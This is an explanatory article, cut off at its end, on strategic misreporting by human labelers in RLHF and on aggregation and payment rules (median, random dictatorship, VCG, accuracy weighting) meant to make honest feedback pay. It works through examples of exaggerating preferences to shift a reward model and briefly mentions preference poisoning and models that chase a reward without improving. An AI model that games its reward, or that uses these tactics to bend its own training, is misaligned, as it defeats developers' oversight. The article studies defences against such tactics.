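# Safeguards against strategic feedback and reward shaping in AI systems trained from human feedback

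## How human feedback becomes a reward, and who can influence it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it for goals they cannot write as a formula, such as answers that are both helpful and tactful. Most people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one, and RLHF converts many such judgements into a numerical reward that a training algorithm can increase. Researchers first tried the method on control problems and later on summarising text. It became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and said it had trained the model this way.

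The reward comes from people's judgements, so those who supply or arrange the judgements can influence what the system ends up valuing, and some may do so deliberately. For example, a paid labeler might mark down accurate answers that flatter a politician they dislike, hoping that the finished model will stop giving them. How much the labeler gains depends on how training turns labels into behaviour.

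### From comparisons to scores

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to questions, mostly by having it imitate example answers. Second, they collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. Third, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores those answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for the second step and about 31,000 for the third when it trained InstructGPT, whose methods it reused for ChatGPT.

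Leading models now go through many rounds of training, using human comparisons, comparisons made by other AI models, and automatic checks on maths and code. Lambert points out that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models. The arithmetic for a single label is therefore reliable for one stage of training, but it doesn't show how much of a current chatbot's behaviour comes from labelers.

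A labeler reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the answer they prefer. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer the labeler preferred. Even when both answers are wrong, the label records which one the labeler ranked higher.

The usual route from these choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

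P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. When the gap is 0, A wins 50% of the time, rising to about 73% at a gap of 1 and about 95% at a gap of 3. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

The reward model is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers fit it by minimising the average of −log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) over the comparison set. Each label pushes the gap between the two answers' scores towards the chosen answer, and the push is stronger when the model gave that choice a lower probability. If the model currently gives A a 70% chance of beating B, a label for A pushes with a strength of 0.3 and a label for B pushes the other way with a strength of 0.7.

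Suppose 100 labelers judge the same pair and 70 prefer A. The fit settles at a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, where the pushes from the two groups cancel (70 × 0.3 = 30 × 0.7). If ten of the 70 report B instead, A's share falls to 60% and the gap shrinks by about half, to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

Only A's supporters can switch their votes, because the 30 people who like B already vote for B and can't exaggerate on this pair. They can exaggerate on other pairs, where they would honestly waver or even prefer the answer they want to suppress. The figures above hold only if the model can fit this one pair freely. A real reward model fits thousands of pairs at once with shared parameters, so in practice some of the shift spills over to other answers that resemble A or B.

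### From scores to behaviour

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model trained hard enough against it tends to find answers that score well without being any better. Developers therefore add a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and the training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

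where a large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small β gives it more freedom to chase reward. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy (the model's rule for choosing answers) is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The trained model's probability for each answer is therefore proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward / β). Training runs only approximate this, but the formula shows that misreports can change the model's answers by changing the reward.

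Z(x) cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so the trained model's odds of giving A over B are the starting model's odds times exp(score gap / β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and there are no other answers. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time on honest labels and 60% after the misreports. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 on honest labels and 58 to 1 after the misreports, so the model still gives A around 98% of the time and a user would hardly notice the change.

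A ten-point shift in labels that barely matters on a settled question can reverse the outcome when labelers are closely split. If misreports lower A's share of the labels from 55% to 45%, the reward gap flips from +0.20 to −0.20, and with β = 0.1 the model goes from giving A 88% of the time to 12%. A few strategic labelers would probably have the most influence for their effort on questions of politics and values, where honest opinion often splits.

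Some methods skip the separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) solves the policy formula for the reward, which gives β × log(π/π₀) plus a term in Z(x). That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's for the same prompt. Developers can put the difference into the Bradley-Terry model and fit the language model directly to the comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) learns from single answers that someone has marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. Both methods still depend on people's judgements, and KTO can directly use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window.

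### Labelers, users and developers

Game theory can describe this situation as a signalling game, in which a sender who can see the state of the world sends a signal to a receiver who cannot (*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, 2025). The sender chooses the signal by considering how the receiver will respond, which is the starting point of the model in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023). In RLHF, the training process is the receiver, and three kinds of people act as senders.

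Labelers have the narrowest control. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) formally models each labeler as receiving a fixed list of prompts and answer pairs and deciding only which answer to mark as better. In practice, labelers can have more control. In Anthropic's early interface, they also wrote the prompts, since they held a conversation with the model before choosing between answers.

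Ordinary users write their own prompts and choose which answers to rate, either with a thumbs up or down or by picking between two answers shown side by side. A determined group of users therefore has some control over which topics the data covers, as well as over the ratings themselves. But Lambert notes that applications differ in whether these ratings train future models or only help a company compare existing ones. Users of a given product may therefore have no influence through their ratings.

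Developers decide nearly everything else. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists the main choices: who labels, what instructions they get, how to check their work, and how to combine their answers when they disagree. Developers also choose which answers to put side by side and how much weight to give each source of data, and they can add their own terms to the reward. The InstructGPT team wrote, "We are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study," and set a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers when screening labelers. Anthropic's early team did not filter on agreement and mostly let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, although it ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases.

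A developer can change what all the labels mean, whereas a labeler affects only some of the tens of thousands. The InstructGPT team announced its influence, so it would be strange to call it manipulation. Coyne worries about developers who keep most of the control but present the result as the judgement of the public or of experts, because responsibility for the model's behaviour then seems to pass to the labelers.

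One could call all of this "sender-side reward shaping". In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding an extra term F to the reward, r′ = r + F, usually to speed up learning. This can also change what the system learns, although some forms of F provably avoid that. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. "Sender-side" would add that the change comes from the people supplying the signals.

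The full phrase does not seem to be in use, however. Researchers write about "strategic feedback" and "strategyproof RLHF" when the senders are labelers with preferences of their own, and about "preference poisoning" when they are attackers. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) uses the term "strategic workers", and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, discusses the topic under "mechanism design for feedback". The nearest phrase is probably "principal-agent reward shaping", which Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues use in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, a paper on conflicts of interest when one party acts on another's behalf. A search for "sender" may also turn up work such as *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), where the sender is a language model that is trained to persuade.

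### Telling a misreport from an honest label

Kleine Buening and colleagues define strategic misreporting precisely. Each labeler has a true reward function and wants the final policy to score well on it. An honest labeler's choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities for that function. A strategic labeler answers as if they had a different reward function, chosen so that the resulting policy scores better on their true one.

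The definition deliberately applies to a labeler's whole pattern of answers rather than to single labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeler sometimes picks the answer they value less (three times in ten when the two answers' values differ by 0.85), so someone who later flips a label may only be correcting a mistake.

Labelers can disagree honestly, as when one wants a blunt reply and another wants a warm one. Standard training handles this disagreement badly even when everyone answers truthfully. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) observes that reward learning typically assumes all the feedback comes from one teacher, even though in practice developers pool feedback from many.

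Unlike someone who misreports strategically, a saboteur aims to damage the system or plant a particular behaviour in it, and need not care how well the policy serves anyone's preferences. Research on this threat usually assumes that an attacker controls some fraction of the data and studies how to train well despite this. Some cases are borderline, such as the labeler with a grudge against a politician. The distinction still matters for defence, because removing the gain from misreporting should stop a strategic labeler but may not stop a saboteur.

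Some ratings are careless, and others come from people who have no real opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same item more than once in two public datasets. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Among 44 cases where someone's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, the researchers attributed 57% to the rater having no underlying preference. That percentage is rough because the sample is small and they sorted the cases by judging their content.

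They also found that, in the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who saw only the lower harm scores might easily suspect a group of labelers of coordinating to make the model more permissive.

It can be unclear what counts as honest feedback. Under what Coyne calls the extension model, a labeler's job is to judge as the developers would, so a labeler who reports their own sincere view instead is doing the task wrong. InstructGPT's instructions asked labelers to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a labeler could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own standards. Two labelers who read the instruction differently will disagree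 on labels even though each is doing what they think the job is.

A single comparison holds one bit of information, so it cannot show whether a vote for B came from a strategist, a saboteur, a tired worker or someone who likes B. More votes on the same pair help, but it takes about 84 before a drop in one response's share of the votes from 70% to 60% exceeds two standard errors, even if the developer already knows the honest share was 70%. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset from NVIDIA, had five annotators per item and at first included only their average score.

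Asking a labeler the same question twice exposes some carelessness, but Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it won't expose someone who consistently reads "helpful" in an unusual way. By the same reasoning, it would miss a strategic labeler who consistently answers according to values they don't hold. To guard against such a labeler, a developer needs something beyond the labels, such as questions with known answers or an aggregation rule that gives labelers nothing to gain by misreporting.

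## What the proofs say about strategic labelers and aggregation rules

An aggregation rule turns many people's feedback into one reward or one policy. It is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Voting theorists have studied this property since the 1970s, and two recent papers apply their results to RLHF and reach conclusions that appear to conflict. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labelers can gain by misreporting under existing methods. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof under certain conditions.

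Both papers use the same simplified model of labelers' tastes. Each answer has a list of numerical features, which might measure its length or bluntness, and each labeler gives every feature a weight. An answer's value to a labeler is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that labeler's weight for it. Total welfare is the sum of these values over all labelers.

### How a labeler gains by exaggerating

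Kleine Buening and colleagues start with two labelers and two features. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and labeler 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer b has (3/4, 0). A developer who estimates each labeler's weights and adds them gets (1, 1), which scores a at 1 and b at 0.75. The model therefore outputs answer a, which is worth 0.5 to each labeler.

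Now labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature and labels as if their weights were (1, −1). The summed weights become (1, 0), so the model chooses b, which scores 0.75, over a, which scores 0.5. Labeler 1's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, labeler 2's falls from 0.5 to 0, and total welfare falls from 1 to 0.75.

Developers infer labelers' weights from their choices instead of asking for them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so a developer who sees many of one person's choices can estimate how strong that person's preferences are. Labeler 1 can therefore fake the dislike by consistently marking down answers that are high on the second feature.

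The rule in this example is Pessimistic Social Welfare, a research method that estimates each labeler's reward and maximises the total. MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler instead, has the same weakness. If labeler 2 has the weights (1/2, 1/2), the rule again selects a when both labelers report honestly, and a is worth 0.5 to each. If labeler 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to labeler 1, so the rule switches to b.

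Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can make the welfare-summing method almost arbitrarily bad. In one instance of their construction, ten labelers each value answer a at 0.99 and b at 0, while an eleventh values b at 0.1 and a at 0. Answer b also scores 0.995 on a feature that nobody cares about. The eleventh labeler claims to care about that feature with a weight of 10, which raises b's score to 9.95, just above a's 9.9. The model switches to b, so the eleventh labeler gains 0.1 and total welfare falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

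The strategy works because the method lets the strategist claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's real one. A tighter cap on weights would limit the harm, but a developer can't easily tell where to set it, and a cap set too low would give too little weight to people who really feel strongly.

### The price of a strategyproof rule

Under a strategyproof rule, labelers would gain nothing by misreporting their preferences. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, every strategyproof rule has some case in which it reaches at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Collecting more comparisons doesn't raise this limit, because it holds even when the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly.

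The proof models RLHF as an election. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed independently in the 1970s that a deterministic voting rule with three or more possible winners is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favourite. The proof applies this theorem to a single prompt with several possible answers, giving each answer its own feature so that a labeler can rank the answers in any order. Each labeler values their favourite answer at 1, their second choice at slightly less than 1, and every other answer at almost 0.

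A strategyproof training method would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow one labeler, the dictator, or only ever choose between two answers. Following the dictator works badly when the dictator likes one answer best and a second almost as much, while everyone else values the second highly and the first not at all. The dictator's choice then yields a welfare of 1, when nearly k was available. A rule limited to two answers does even worse if all the labelers want something else.

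Adding chance to the rule doesn't solve the developer's problem. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules confined to a fixed pair of outcomes. Suppose ten labelers have ten different favourites but share a second choice that each likes nearly as much. The shared choice is worth almost 10 in total and each favourite about 1. A dictatorship never selects the shared choice because it is no one's favourite. The fixed pairs could include it, but when enough outcomes could be the shared choice, at least one of them has almost no chance of being selected through the pairs.

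The limit is a worst case, and it requires people to have fairly specific preferences. However, a compromise that is nobody's favourite does not seem unusual for a chatbot that answers questions about politics or religion.

### Replacing the sum with a median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's observed choices most probable. The method has four steps:

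1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that person's comparisons alone.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing the weights that remain plausible given the limited data.
3. Pick one plausible set of weights per labeler and take the median of each feature's weights. Doing this for every possible pick gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of those medians, and train the model towards the policy with the highest such score.

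Adding a third labeler to the earlier example shows why the median resists exaggeration. The honest weights are now (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), and both the sum (1, 2) and the median (0, 1) favour a. If labeler 1 reports (1, −2) instead, the sum becomes (1, 0) and b wins. The weights on the second feature are then −2, 1 and 1, so their median is still 1. The overall median stays at (0, 1) and the model still gives a. Labeler 1 could not change this by reporting a weight below −2 on the second feature.

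The median also ignores the strength of honest preferences. If labeler 1's true weights were (100, 0), b would be worth 75 in total and a only 51, but the model would still give a.

A median of this kind is strategyproof only if the average feature values that policies can reach form a hyperrectangle, a box in which any feature can rise or fall without changing the others. The best policy then maximizes each feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes each feature whose median weight is negative. Since only the sign of the median weight matters, labelers are in effect voting yes or no on each feature separately.

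The two-answer example does not satisfy this assumption, because a policy can only mix a and b. The median happened to resist manipulation there, but a labeler in a different trio can manipulate it. Suppose the true weights are (4, 4), (0, 1) and (8, 0). The median is (4, 1), which scores b at 3 and a at 2.5. The first labeler would get 4 from a and only 3 from b, so they hide their interest in the first feature by reporting (0, 4). The median becomes (0, 1), and a wins. Real answers probably resemble this case more than the box, since a model can hardly add caveats without adding length.

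The median also avoids the 1/k limit because of the box. In the voting proof, choosing one answer means giving up all the others, so a policy can't set the features independently.

Even with the box, the guarantee is only approximate, because estimation errors can flip the sign of a weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most that a labeler can gain by misreporting is

gain ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

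where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, d the number of features, and C a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. In words, the temptation shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes. The factor κ measures coverage. It is large if some policy would differ from others in ways that the labeler's comparisons barely touch. A false report could push the model towards any policy at all, so the comparisons must cover every policy, and not just the good ones. Labelers can't influence κ, since it depends on the answer pairs they see, but the developer who chooses the pairs can. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that if the developer only wants honesty to pay when everyone else is honest, it is enough to cover the policy that honest reports would produce.

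Their other bound concerns how far average welfare falls short of the best achievable:

loss ≤ C × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ* measures coverage of the best policy alone. The left-hand term is the error from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The right-hand term is the error from estimating weights with limited data, and it grows with the number of labelers unless each one also labels much more data. The same bound applies if labelers exaggerate the size of their weights but keep the signs, because under the box assumption exaggeration can only make a sign less likely to be misread.

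These bounds give a developer with ordinary data very little assurance, though a loose bound doesn't show that the method performs badly. With 100 labelers and 15 features, k × √(d/n) falls to 1 only when each person has made 150,000 comparisons, ignoring the constant and the coverage. The annotators Wojtowicz and colleagues studied in Community Alignment, a public dataset, made an average of 57 each.

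The left-hand term has a further problem. It relies on the median of the labelers' weights approaching their mean as more people join, but the supporting lemma assumes only that the weights come from a distribution with thin tails, which doesn't guarantee this. If one labeler in ten gives a feature a weight of 20 and the others give it −1, the mean is +1.1 and the median is −1 however many people take part. The method would then push the feature down even though pushing it up would increase total welfare. The promised convergence to the best policy therefore requires people's weights to be spread fairly evenly around the mean, which they aren't when a minority cares intensely about something the majority mildly dislikes.

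### When ordinary RLHF works as a vote

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach their more hopeful result by changing both the training method and the task. They study ordinary pooled RLHF, which combines everyone's comparisons and fits one set of weights, ignoring who made each comparison. After training, the model answers a series of questions by choosing between two given answers.

In question-by-question voting, every labeler backs one of the two answers to each question. The rule can be a majority vote, a lottery weighted by votes, or any other rule that follows a unanimous vote and never makes an answer less likely when more people back it. All such rules are strategyproof because a labeler's total value is a sum over questions, and their vote on one question affects only that question's term. An honest vote is therefore best for every term. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard-Satterthwaite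 theorem, which applies only when there are three or more possible winners.

Pooled RLHF works like one of these rules. Once training has settled, the model's predicted choices match the labelers' vote shares on average for each feature. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that everyone's welfare is then exactly what it would be if, for each question, someone drew a labeler at random and followed their choice. This amounts to an honest vote only if labels are free of error, so that each labeler always picks the answer they value more, and the questions in training match those in use.

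The two papers' results are consistent when this procedure is applied to the original example. Labeler 1 votes for b, labeler 2 votes for a, and the model gives each answer half the time. Labeler 1 would like b more often but has already voted for it and cannot give that vote more weight. Under the summing method, labeler 1 gained by claiming a stronger dislike of the second feature, which a vote between a and b cannot express. Both of the methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues show to be manipulable estimate several people's rewards and then combine them, so the strength of reported preferences affects the result, whereas only their direction matters when error-free votes are pooled.

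Honest voting has a cost here too. Expected welfare is 0.875, whereas the summing method with honest reports achieved 1.

### Which conditions real training breaks

Pooled RLHF stops being strategyproof when labels are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeler who values A one point above B and answers honestly picks A 73% of the time. Picking A every time would move the trained model further toward that labeler's preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that claiming stronger preferences always helps the labeler in this setting, so no report is optimal.

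This is a fairly mild form of manipulation, since the labeler always votes for the answer they truly prefer. If everyone did it, the result would again be the question-by-question vote. Labelers who continue to waver honestly lose out. The bound on the gap between noisy training and the clean vote is proportional to e^(−m), where m is the difference in value on a labeler's closest question. The factor is 5% when m is 3 but 90% when m is 0.1, so the guarantee is weakest on questions where people barely prefer one answer.

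Such questions seem common. In one of the datasets Wojtowicz and colleagues use, about who should receive a donated kidney, people gave different answers to 6.9% of repeated questions. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went undetected. A developer can't count on the errors averaging out, because the less consistent raters Ghafouri and colleagues studied leaned in one direction.

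Pooled RLHF matches a vote when the model gives each answer as often as the fitted scores predict. If the starting model is equally likely to give each answer, this corresponds to a KL penalty of β = 1. A lower β makes the model favor high-scoring answers more strongly, which can let labelers benefit from lying even when labels are free of error and the questions match.

Suppose three labelers vote on all six pairings of four answers to one prompt. Two of them rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D. The pooled fit scores A 0.69 higher than B. If the third labeler instead falsely votes for C and D over A, those two losses lower A's score enough that the fit puts B 0.44 above A. The table shows how often the model would give one answer over another.

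| Choice | β = 1, honest | β = 1, misreport | β = 0.1, honest | β = 0.1, misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 33% | 61% | 0.1% | 99% |
| A over C | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| B over C | 100% | 78% | 100% | 100% |

At β = 1 the lie hurts the third labeler, who gets B over A more often but also gets C and D more often. If B, A, C and D are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to them, and the six pairings come up equally often, they lose an average of about 0.17 per question. At β = 0.1 the false votes have almost no effect on the choices between A and C or between A and D, so the labeler still gets B over A more often and gains an average of about 0.16 per question.

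This is a known weakness of the Borda count, in which an answer earns a point from each voter for every rival ranked below it. With honest votes A leads B by 8 points to 7, but after the misreport B leads by 7 to 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues argued in 2023 that standard reward learning implicitly uses a Borda count when people differ in ways the model's inputs don't capture. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the resulting incentive to misreport. Rawat says more cautiously that standard fitting can encode "Borda-like" rules. In the case above, the fitted order matches the Borda order exactly because the labelers compared every pair equally often. The two orders can differ when some pairs are compared more often than others.

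*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, including Condorcet-consistent ones, which choose the answer that beats each rival head to head, if one exists. Such a rule would keep the third labeler's lie from working, since A still beats B, C and D by two votes to one. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem guarantees that some other group of voters could manipulate the rule, though perhaps less easily.

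Chatbot training also fits the remaining conditions poorly. A chatbot chooses its reply from a vast number of possibilities, and strategyproof rules do badly when there are many options. Developers gather comparisons before the final model exists, and further training then changes the answers it gives, so the questions in training come to differ from those in use. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know the distribution of questions in use. They also say that their guarantees are exact only if the features stay fixed while training adjusts a simple layer on top. Their result is best read as explaining where the incentive to lie comes from, and it gives little reason to believe that a deployed chatbot is safe from strategic labelers.

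### Drawing a labeler at random

When every labeler has the same share of the votes on every question, the lottery that pooled RLHF imitates is a random dictatorship, which draws one labeler at random and follows the preferences that person reported. Labelers can't gain by lying, because their reports matter only if they are drawn, and in that case they want the model to follow their true preferences.

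If no labeler's value for any answer is negative, the rule always achieves at least 1/k of the maximum welfare. Let u_j(y) be labeler j's value for answer y, W(y) the total over all labelers, y_i labeler i's favourite answer, and y* the answer with the highest total.

1. Each labeler has a 1/k chance of being drawn, so expected welfare is (1/k) × [W(y_1) + … + W(y_k)].
2. No value is negative, so W(y_i) ≥ u_i(y_i), and since y_i is i's favourite, u_i(y_i) ≥ u_i(y*).
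3. Expected welfare is therefore at least (1/k) × [u_1(y*) + … + u_k(y*)] = W(y*) / k.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume non-negative values, and they show that no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 1/k. Random dictatorship therefore offers the best possible guarantee when labelers may rank the answers in any order.

Wojtowicz and colleagues nevertheless prove that the loss from random dictatorship has no limit. They measure welfare relative to a coin toss between the two answers, so a labeler who usually gets the answer that is worse for them has a negative value, and line 2 of the derivation fails. For example, suppose one person gets +10 from A and −10 from B, and nine others each get −1 from A and +1 from B. Answer A is best, with a total of +1. Random dictatorship picks B nine times in ten, so its average total is −0.8, which is worse than the coin toss's average of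 0.

If we measure the same people's values from each person's worst outcome, A is worth 20 to the one person and nothing to the other nine, while B is worth nothing to the one and 2 to each of the nine. The best total is 20 and random dictatorship averages 18.2, so the rule appears to achieve 91% of the best. The loss is 1.8 on either scale, so the two results are compatible. A developer who reads that a rule achieves some percentage of the best welfare should check where zero was set on the scale.

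Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model's own randomness can reproduce the lottery on average, without a separate model for each labeler. The match is exact in most cases and can be made as accurate as desired in the rest. The drawback is that minority views appear in the model's responses in proportion to how many labelers hold them. If 2% of labelers want the model to help with a dangerous request, a faithful random dictatorship would help 2% of the time.

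To estimate how much welfare is lost under random dictatorship in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, a dataset of over 200,000 comparisons from five countries. They reduced the text of the answers to 15 features, fitted weights on them for each person, and calculated the annotators' welfare under each rule. Random dictatorship lost 26.0% of the best achievable welfare, measured against a coin toss. The loss was 15.7% for the kidney decisions, 31.0% for a charity's food deliveries and 41.8% for trolley problems, in which people choose whom a vehicle should spare. Losses were larger where majorities were narrower.

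These losses are moderate compared with the worst case, which is unlimited and requires a small group with intense preferences facing a mildly opposed majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find that pattern in their data. Some annotators in Community Alignment still fared worse under the safeguard than under a coin toss, as did some under pooled RLHF and under the rule that maximises total welfare. The fitted weights predicted about three-quarters of each person's held-out choices, so the percentages rest on a rough estimate of people's preferences. The calculation also assumes those weights are honest, so it estimates the losses from the safeguard but not how much manipulation it would prevent.

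## Paying and checking labelers: what the economic models show

The 1/k limit applies to rules that only choose a policy. If the developer can also charge or pay labelers, a rule can be strategyproof and still pick the policy with the highest total value. The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973 for auctions and public projects. It charges each person the loss that their report causes everyone else.

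### Charging labelers for their influence

Suppose three labelers can put a dollar value on each of two candidate policies, A and B.

| Labeler | Value of A | Value of B | Charge if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5 | $0 | $4 |
| 2 | $0 | $3 | $0 |
| 3 | $0 | $1 | $0 |

A wins by $5 to $4. Without labeler 1, B would have won, and B is worth $4 to the other two, so labeler 1 pays $4 and comes out $1 ahead. Removing labeler 2 or labeler 3 would not change the winner, so they pay nothing.

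If labeler 2 claimed that B is worth $10, B would win by $11 to $5, and the combined value to labelers 1 and 3 would drop from $5 to $1. Labeler 2 would pay that $4 difference for a policy worth $3 to them. Labeler 1 can't gain by lying either. A higher claim leaves the charge at $4, because the charge depends only on the others' values, and a claim below $4 makes B win.

The same reasoning works for any number of people and policies. After the charge, a labeler's net gain equals the total value of the chosen policy (their own true value plus everyone else's reported value) minus an amount their report can't affect. Each labeler therefore wants the developer to maximise that total, and an honest report makes the developer do so.

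This protects against a labeler who lies alone, but not against two who coordinate. If labelers 2 and 3 both claim $10 for B, B wins by $20 to $5. B would still win if either of them left, so neither pays anything.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply VCG to language models. Their participants are paying customers, such as hospitals in one city that share a fine-tuned model and its cost. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises the groups' total expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without charges, a group that places some value on every answer, but not the same value, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. The charge that removes this gain is

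charge to group i = S₋ᵢ(model trained without i) − S₋ᵢ(model trained with i)

where S₋ᵢ is the other groups' total reward minus the penalty. Sun and colleagues prove that honesty is then every group's best strategy and never leaves a group with a net loss. With a KL penalty, any other charge that makes honesty best can differ from this one only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. A developer could therefore pay hired labelers a flat fee and deduct the charge, which seems more realistic than sending them a bill.

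If the reward model used in training differs from the reported one by at most ε on every answer, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences under this scheme. The extra computation is a bigger problem than this error, since the formula needs another training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest reusing checkpoints from the main run, which weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early, which can leave the provider owing money to the groups.

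They tested the charges on Llama-2 7B with two simulated groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other humorous ones, and ran a second test on summaries. A group could gain by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but the charges cancelled both gains. The provider in these tests chose from a limited set of blended models, and no people took part.

Labelers normally report comparisons, not complete reward models. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates each person's costs from K comparisons and computes VCG payments from the estimates. It proves that, with high probability, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√K, where d is the number of features that determine a person's costs. When the planner alternates between asking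 questions and acting on the answers for T rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than about T^(2/3), so the average gain per round goes to zero.

Their application is an electricity market in which households let the grid adjust their heating. In simulations with 1,000 comparisons per household, the largest gain from any lie tested was 0.03 under VCG and 0.22 under a rule that pays households whatever cost they claim.

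Chatbot labelers would fit the assumptions less well. With d features, the theorem requires more than d(d+1)/2 comparisons per person. That is more than 120 for 15 features, but annotators in the Community Alignment dataset averaged 57. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the planner knows how noisy each person's choices are. Without that knowledge, the planner couldn't tell whether a very consistent labeler had strong preferences or was just careful, and so couldn't convert their choices into dollars. They add that VCG doesn't balance its budget, so the planner may have to put in money.

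### Weighting labelers by past accuracy

A developer can also reward accuracy with influence, without any payments. In the scheme that Hao and Duan (2024) propose in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each labeler reports a probability that answer A is better than answer B. The developer trains on a weighted average of the reports, later learns which answer really was better, and updates each labeler's weight:

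new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error on one comparison is the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if A proved better and 0 if B did. The constant α sets how fast inaccurate labelers lose influence.

With squared error, labelers minimize their expected error by reporting what they believe. A labeler who believes A has a 70% chance of being better expects an error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 from reporting 0.7, and 0.30 from exaggerating and reporting 1. With α = 0.1, the honest labeler keeps an average of 97.9% of their weight in each such round, and the exaggerator keeps 97%. After 100 rounds, the honest labeler's expected weight is about 2.5 times the exaggerator's.

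Small changes to the weight update can remove the incentive to report truthfully. Hedge, a standard online learning method, multiplies each weight by exp(−η × error) instead. Hao and Duan prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that Hedge rewards exaggeration. For example, with η = 0.5, a labeler who is 70% confident gets the highest expected weight by reporting about 75%.

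Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the developer's total squared error minus that of the single most accurate labeler, whom the developer can identify only afterwards. Over T rounds with N labelers, they show that

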